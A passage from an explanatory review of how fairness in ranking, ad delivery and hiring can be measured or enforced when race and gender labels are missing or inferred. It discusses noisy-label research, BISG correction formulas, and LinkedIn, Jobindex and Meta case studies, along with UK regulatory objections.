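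These results are weaker evidence than they appear that fair classifiers can cope with bad labels. When half the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about sex. Most of the fair classifiers still treated men and women about equally, so their fairness cannot have come from the labels. A more likely reason is that several of them, including exponentiated gradient reduction, do not use sex when they make a prediction. DetConstSort cannot avoid using it, because it needs a label for every person it ranks.

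Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson still advise caution about classifiers that need no demographic data. Choosing one requires testing it on people whose attributes are known, and a classifier that passes may become unfair as the people it handles change. An operator needs some accurate demographic data to detect this.

### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

Much of the newer research also concerns how to train a model, whereas re-ranking changes only the finished list. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, sorts methods for incomplete data into six families and separates those that change the training data from those that change the training process.

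*FairSplit* (2026), a paper on fair classification, tested the effects of wrong and missing labels separately by corrupting the labels in a collection of face photographs. The table shows the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. Ordinary training with no fairness rule gave a gap of 52.8 points.

| Share of labels affected | Gap with wrong labels | Gap with missing labels |
|---|---|---|
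| 10% | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 53.1 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| 70% | Not tested | 46.5 |

Removing 30% of the labels did about as much harm as making 10% of them wrong, and making 30% wrong eliminated the benefit. This suggests that developers training a model should leave doubtful labels blank instead of guessing. But the removed labels were chosen at random, and in practice the people whom a tool can't classify, or who decline to answer, may differ from everyone else.

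In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed a more cautious way to train models that score people. The method aims to keep AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, similar within and between groups. It requires fairness for every group make-up that the true labels could plausibly have, given an estimate of how many recorded labels are wrong. It had the smallest violations at every noise level on three standard datasets, often by narrow margins. On census income data with half the group labels flipped, its violation was 0.032, against 0.037 for two ordinary fair methods and 0.077 with no fairness rule. Flipping half the labels made them pure noise, but the ordinary methods still kept most of their advantage over no rule, so here too the labels cannot explain the improvement.

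*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) contains counterexamples in which a model is perfectly fair with respect to each person's most likely group but unfair with respect to their true group. Earlier papers had mostly looked for conditions under which fairness on inferred labels carries over to real groups. The counterexamples confirm that an operator needs evidence that such conditions hold.

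Uncertain labels can also distort measurements of fairness. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), using inferred race as a category mixes the groups together and tends to shrink the measured disparities, even when the labels are accurate overall. At the synthetic test's false discovery rates of 40% and 10%, a simple comparison of averages would show only half the real gap. In real data, the errors can also correlate with location or income, which may make a disparity look larger.

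Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, offer a partial remedy, which is to estimate each group's share of a list without relying on individual labels. Suppose that a tool recognises 80% of women and mistakes 10% of men for women. If it labels 24% of a list as women, the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{0.24 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.20$$

or 20%. The difficulty is that a tool's error rates vary from one search to another. The researchers therefore run each search a second time on a pool of items with known labels, and work out the correction from those results.

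They tested this on Wikipedia articles with 97 searches and a pool of 10,000 labelled articles. Their best method, a more elaborate version of this correction, estimated fairness more accurately than counting the inferred labels when there were more than two groups. With two groups, the improvement was not statistically significant. The method measures fairness without reordering the ranking, but it could reveal a failure that an operator's inferred labels hide, such as the one behind the skew of exactly 1 in the ten-candidate example. To use it, a hiring platform would need a pool of candidates who had disclosed their attributes, and those candidates may not resemble the ones who don't disclose.

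Where no such pool exists, an operator can sometimes still calculate limits on a group's success rate. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes a way to combine separate datasets, such as a company's decisions and public population figures, and find every joint pattern consistent with both. Suppose that 90% of applicants reach a shortlist and 30% of applicants are Black. Even if the 10% who missed out were all Black, two-thirds of Black applicants would still have reached the shortlist, so their success rate is at least that high. If only 40% of applicants reach the shortlist, the success rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

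## What should an organisation do when it lacks demographic data?

An organisation that guesses people's race or gender can use the guesses to decide where each person goes in a ranking, as Ghosh and colleagues did in their 2021 experiments. It can also use them to estimate how groups fare without changing the ranking, which the experiments did not test. Wrong guesses are less of a problem for these estimates, because an analyst can sometimes correct a group's average for errors that would put individuals in the wrong place.

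### When an analyst can correct the errors

Suppose that a hiring platform labels 1,000 applicants Black and 1,000 white. It knows from an earlier check that 70% of the people it labels Black are Black, that 10% of the people it labels white are Black too, and that everyone else is white. In reality, 20% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants reach the shortlist, but the platform sees a smaller gap. Of the 1,000 people labelled Black, 140 Black and 120 white applicants get through, or 26%. Of the 1,000 labelled white, 20 Black and 360 white applicants get through, or 38%. The mixing has shrunk a 20-point gap to 12 points. To undo this, the platform divides by the difference between the two shares of Black applicants:

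$$\frac{38 - 26}{0.70 - 0.10} = 20 \text{ points}$$

This doesn't correct any individual's label. The platform still can't tell which 300 of the 1,000 people labelled Black are white, so a re-ranking algorithm would give places meant for Black applicants to some of those 300.

The correction also assumes that mislabelled people have the same outcomes as the rest of their real group. That is doubtful with BISG, which estimates race from surname and address. The white people it labels Black will often live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and may differ from other white people in income or schooling. Suppose only 20% of these mislabelled white people reach the shortlist, while everyone else's chances stay the same.

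| | Mislabelled people are typical | Mislabelled white people do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, labelled Black | 26% | 20% |
| Success rate, labelled white | 38% | 38% |
| Apparent gap | 12 points | 18 points |
| Corrected gap | 20 points | 30 points |
| True gap | 20 points | 15 points |

In the right-hand column, the correction makes a fairly good estimate much worse. An organisation therefore needs some true labels to find out how often its tool is wrong about its own users and whether those errors are correlated with the outcome.

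### Measuring race at LinkedIn

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn estimates racial disparities in its ranking and recommendation systems without keeping a race label for any member. The responsible-AI team has the demographic estimates, and the product team has the outcomes, such as how relevant each recommended candidate was.

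1. The responsible-AI team uses BISG to give each member a probability for each of six racial and ethnic categories. It combines these with the few self-reports that LinkedIn has, after randomly changing about one in twenty of them. It also blurs the most confident probabilities, so that nobody can tell a self-report from an estimate.
2. The product team encrypts its outcomes. Both teams encrypt the member IDs in a way that lets them match rows without seeing whose they are, and the software then deletes the IDs.
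3. The responsible-AI team multiplies the encrypted outcomes by the race probabilities and adds them up, without decrypting them.
4. The product team decrypts only the group results.

The result for group $g$ is a weighted average,

$$\mu_g = \frac{\sum_i P_{ig}\,v_i}{\sum_i P_{ig}}$$

where $P_{ig}$ is the probability that member $i$ belongs to the group and $v_i$ is the outcome. Nobody receives a single racial label, which avoids one source of error. But the formula can still understate a gap badly. In the left-hand column of the hiring example, with probabilities of 70% and 10%, it gives success rates of 27.5% for Black applicants and 35% for white applicants. That is a gap of 7.5 points instead of 20, although every probability is correct. The formula is accurate if race makes no difference among people with the same surname and neighbourhood, and a recruiter who discriminates on sight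 breaks that condition. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that vague estimates pull measured disparities towards zero.

They report two tests. In a system that ranks members, they compared neighbours on the list. If people from one group often rank just above people from another but turn out to be less relevant, the ranking favours the first group. They merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and found no significant bias in the top six ranks. In a system that recommends items to members, the quality of the recommendations did not differ significantly by race.

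These results rule out less than they seem to. The confidence intervals cover sampling error but not errors in BISG. LinkedIn also counts a difference between groups as significant only when their intervals do not overlap, which can miss significant differences because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

Osoba and colleagues do not state a formal ban on using the estimates to rank people, but the software deletes all data on individual members after each measurement, which makes such use impractical. A bad result might lead engineers to change a model, but it would not move anyone up or down because of their surname. LinkedIn has gone further with gender, re-ranking recruiters' search results using labels inferred from first names.

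Few organisations could copy the whole system, because testing the two-team software cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable ordinary software. But the weighted averages work without encryption, so a smaller organisation could calculate them if it protected the data in a simpler way.

### Filling in gender at a Danish job portal

Inference is easier to defend when an organisation can check it against its own users. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, measured gender bias at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which had stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. The researchers inferred the missing genders from about 600,000 pairs of first names and self-reported genders in the portal's own records, giving each person the gender most common for their name. When they tested this method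 on users whose gender they knew, it labelled 94.5% of them. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 99.25 out of 100.

They used the labels only to compare outcomes, across 58,765 vacancies. If the portal had simply contacted the candidates at the top of its software's list, it would have contacted women at about 70% of the rate for men. Recruiters who ignored the software and searched for themselves reached 81%, and those who looked at its suggestions before searching reached 85%. (Recruiters chose when to look, so the last difference may partly reflect the kind of vacancy.)

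All the trends held when Kaya and Bogers repeated the analysis with self-reported gender alone. This supports the inferred labels better than the F1 score does, because it tests the conclusion itself. A weakness is that the people without a label probably include many with uncommon or foreign names, who may fare differently with recruiters.

Jobindex had hidden names, photos and gender from recruiters' search results, but it needed gender data to find out that women were still under-represented.

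### Auditing a platform from outside

Outside auditors usually cannot see data on individuals. To test an advertising platform for bias, they show two ads to the same audience at the same time and compare who saw each one. If one ad reaches a smaller share of Black users than the other, the platform's algorithm is the likely cause, because the audience and the competition from other advertisers were the same.

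Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied ad audits that use BISG to choose the audience. In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, 47% of the people BISG labelled Black were white, and another 3% belonged to other groups. A re-ranking algorithm that relied on these labels could give about half the places it reserved for Black people to people who are not Black.

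In an audit, the same errors hide discrimination. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, wrong labels always shrink a real skew and never create a false one. Suppose one ad's audience is 43.5% Black and the other's is 50%, a skew of 6.5 points. With the North Carolina error rates, their formulas give an apparent skew of only about 2.2 points. An auditor with some 2,000 views per ad would attribute that to chance.

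Their correction uses known error rates, much like the division in the hiring example. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, it revealed real skews of roughly 4 to 13 points that did not show up with the uncorrected labels. Real audits would be harder because an auditor would have to estimate the error rates, while the simulations used exactly the rates that the correction assumed. The correction also magnifies chance variation along with the skew, and the significance test doesn't account for this, so the method could raise false alarms.

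### Meta's adjustment of housing ads

Meta uses inferred race to change which ads people see, but it works from group totals. In 2022 it settled a US Department of Justice case alleging discriminatory advertising and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads. While an ad runs, VRS uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of the ad's views so far, assigning a person to a racial group when the probability passes 50%. Gender comes from users' own reports.

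VRS compares each group's share of the ad's views with the group's share of all ad views that the target audience received in the previous 30 days. *Variance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If women account for 50% of the earlier views and 60% of the views of this ad, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to match the earlier shares. When the shares differ, a model raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. The model receives a summary of each user's data, but not their race. The settlement requires a racial variance of at most 10% for 81% of housing ads with 1,000 or more views.

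In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested VRS as ordinary advertisers. They took six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each ad normally and again falsely declared as a housing ad, which switched VRS on. Each run cost $20, lasted a day and targeted about 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender. Meta does not report viewers' race, so the researchers targeted Black voters in some media markets and white voters in others, then used the location figures to work out viewers' race. Their check therefore used the race in voter records and did not depend on BISG.

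They ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure gender. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of its 18 pairs, which left little to improve.

For the race result, the researchers could not see the target shares that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the runs with VRS. Those runs were therefore bound to look close to the estimated targets. Meta's figures make the result more credible, because they show that about 43% of the people Meta had matched to accounts were Black, close to the 42% that the researchers had estimated.

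So VRS brought ad delivery closer to balance by recorded race even though it relied on inferred race. A likely reason is that it adjusts delivery repeatedly and mainly has to identify which group is getting too few views. Labelling errors that make the imbalance look smaller don't change which group that is. VRS also works with hundreds or thousands of views, and showing a few ads to the wrong person wouldn't deprive anyone of a job, as an error in a recruiter's top ten could. Imana and colleagues still recommend that Meta use algorithms that allow for errors in the labels.

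VRS made ad delivery more balanced, but on average, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it. When the researchers instead split the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they usually reached more people in every group than VRS did. However, this approach requires a label for each person. The researchers had voter records, but Meta would have to infer race and act on each guess.

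Meta also applies VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement does not cover, but the effect there was much weaker. Black users received 60–65% of the views of the hair product ad without VRS, 55–60% when the researchers declared it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they declared it as a housing ad.

### What the UK regulator objects to

Inferring sensitive traits can break the law even when an organisation only wants to look for bias. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited providers of AI recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024. Some tools used predicted gender, ethnicity or age to help recruiters find candidates who would make their workforce more diverse, according to the ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report*. Other providers inferred these traits to monitor their tools. They often guessed gender and ethnicity from a candidate's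 name and added the result to the information they already held, as barristers explain in Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*.

The ICO criticised providers for often processing inferred data without a lawful basis and without telling the candidate, Tech Monitor reported. Providers had also failed to recognise that such guesses can count as special category data, which is sensitive information that carries extra legal duties, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. ICO (2024) told providers who had inferred gender and ethnicity from names to collect accurate information instead.

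LinkedIn's method would reduce the amount of sensitive data stored, but it still involves estimating each person's race. LinkedIn leaves out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. Osoba and colleagues doubt that the method would transfer easily to the EU. BISG needs detailed census tables and an agreed set of categories, while the divisions that matter in Europe, such as migration status, religion or Roma descent, vary from country to country.

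### Asking people

Ghosh and colleagues also propose collecting demographic data deliberately instead of inferring it, but they attach conditions.

The categories on the form limit who can benefit from a fairness rule. If the form offers only two genders, the rule cannot help non-binary people. LinkedIn uses official US race categories from 1997, which have no separate entry for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. The government added one in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Until a company adds this category, it cannot measure how its software treats people in that group.

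An organisation must also decide whether it needs data on how people describe themselves or on how others perceive them. The choice depends on the harm it wants to prevent. Airbnb uses perceived race to study discrimination by hosts, because a host who discriminates is reacting to a guest's name or photo. A programme that aims to widen access for a particular community would more naturally use self-identification.

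Sorting people into official categories can also reinforce the divisions that the organisation wants to overcome, and someone may later use the data to discriminate. Jobindex stopped asking about gender to avoid that danger. It could instead have kept asking and hidden the answers from recruiters, which would have protected candidates and made bias easier to measure.

An organisation that asks people for demographic data may not get enough answers. Those who told LinkedIn their race were also unrepresentative of its members, as about 35% of the white respondents held senior roles, compared with an estimated 23% of white members overall. DetConstSort needs a label for every candidate, so a sample like this is not enough to run it. The organisation can still use the sample to check how often an inference tool is wrong about the people who answered, and whether their outcomes differ by race.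 Regulation B generally bars US car-loan companies from even asking about race.

Finally, if people do not want to disclose their race or gender, or if somebody could misuse the answers, Ghosh and colleagues want designers to consider seriously whether an algorithm should rank people at all. An employer with forty applicants could have someone read every application, but a platform that searches millions of profiles has to put them in some order.
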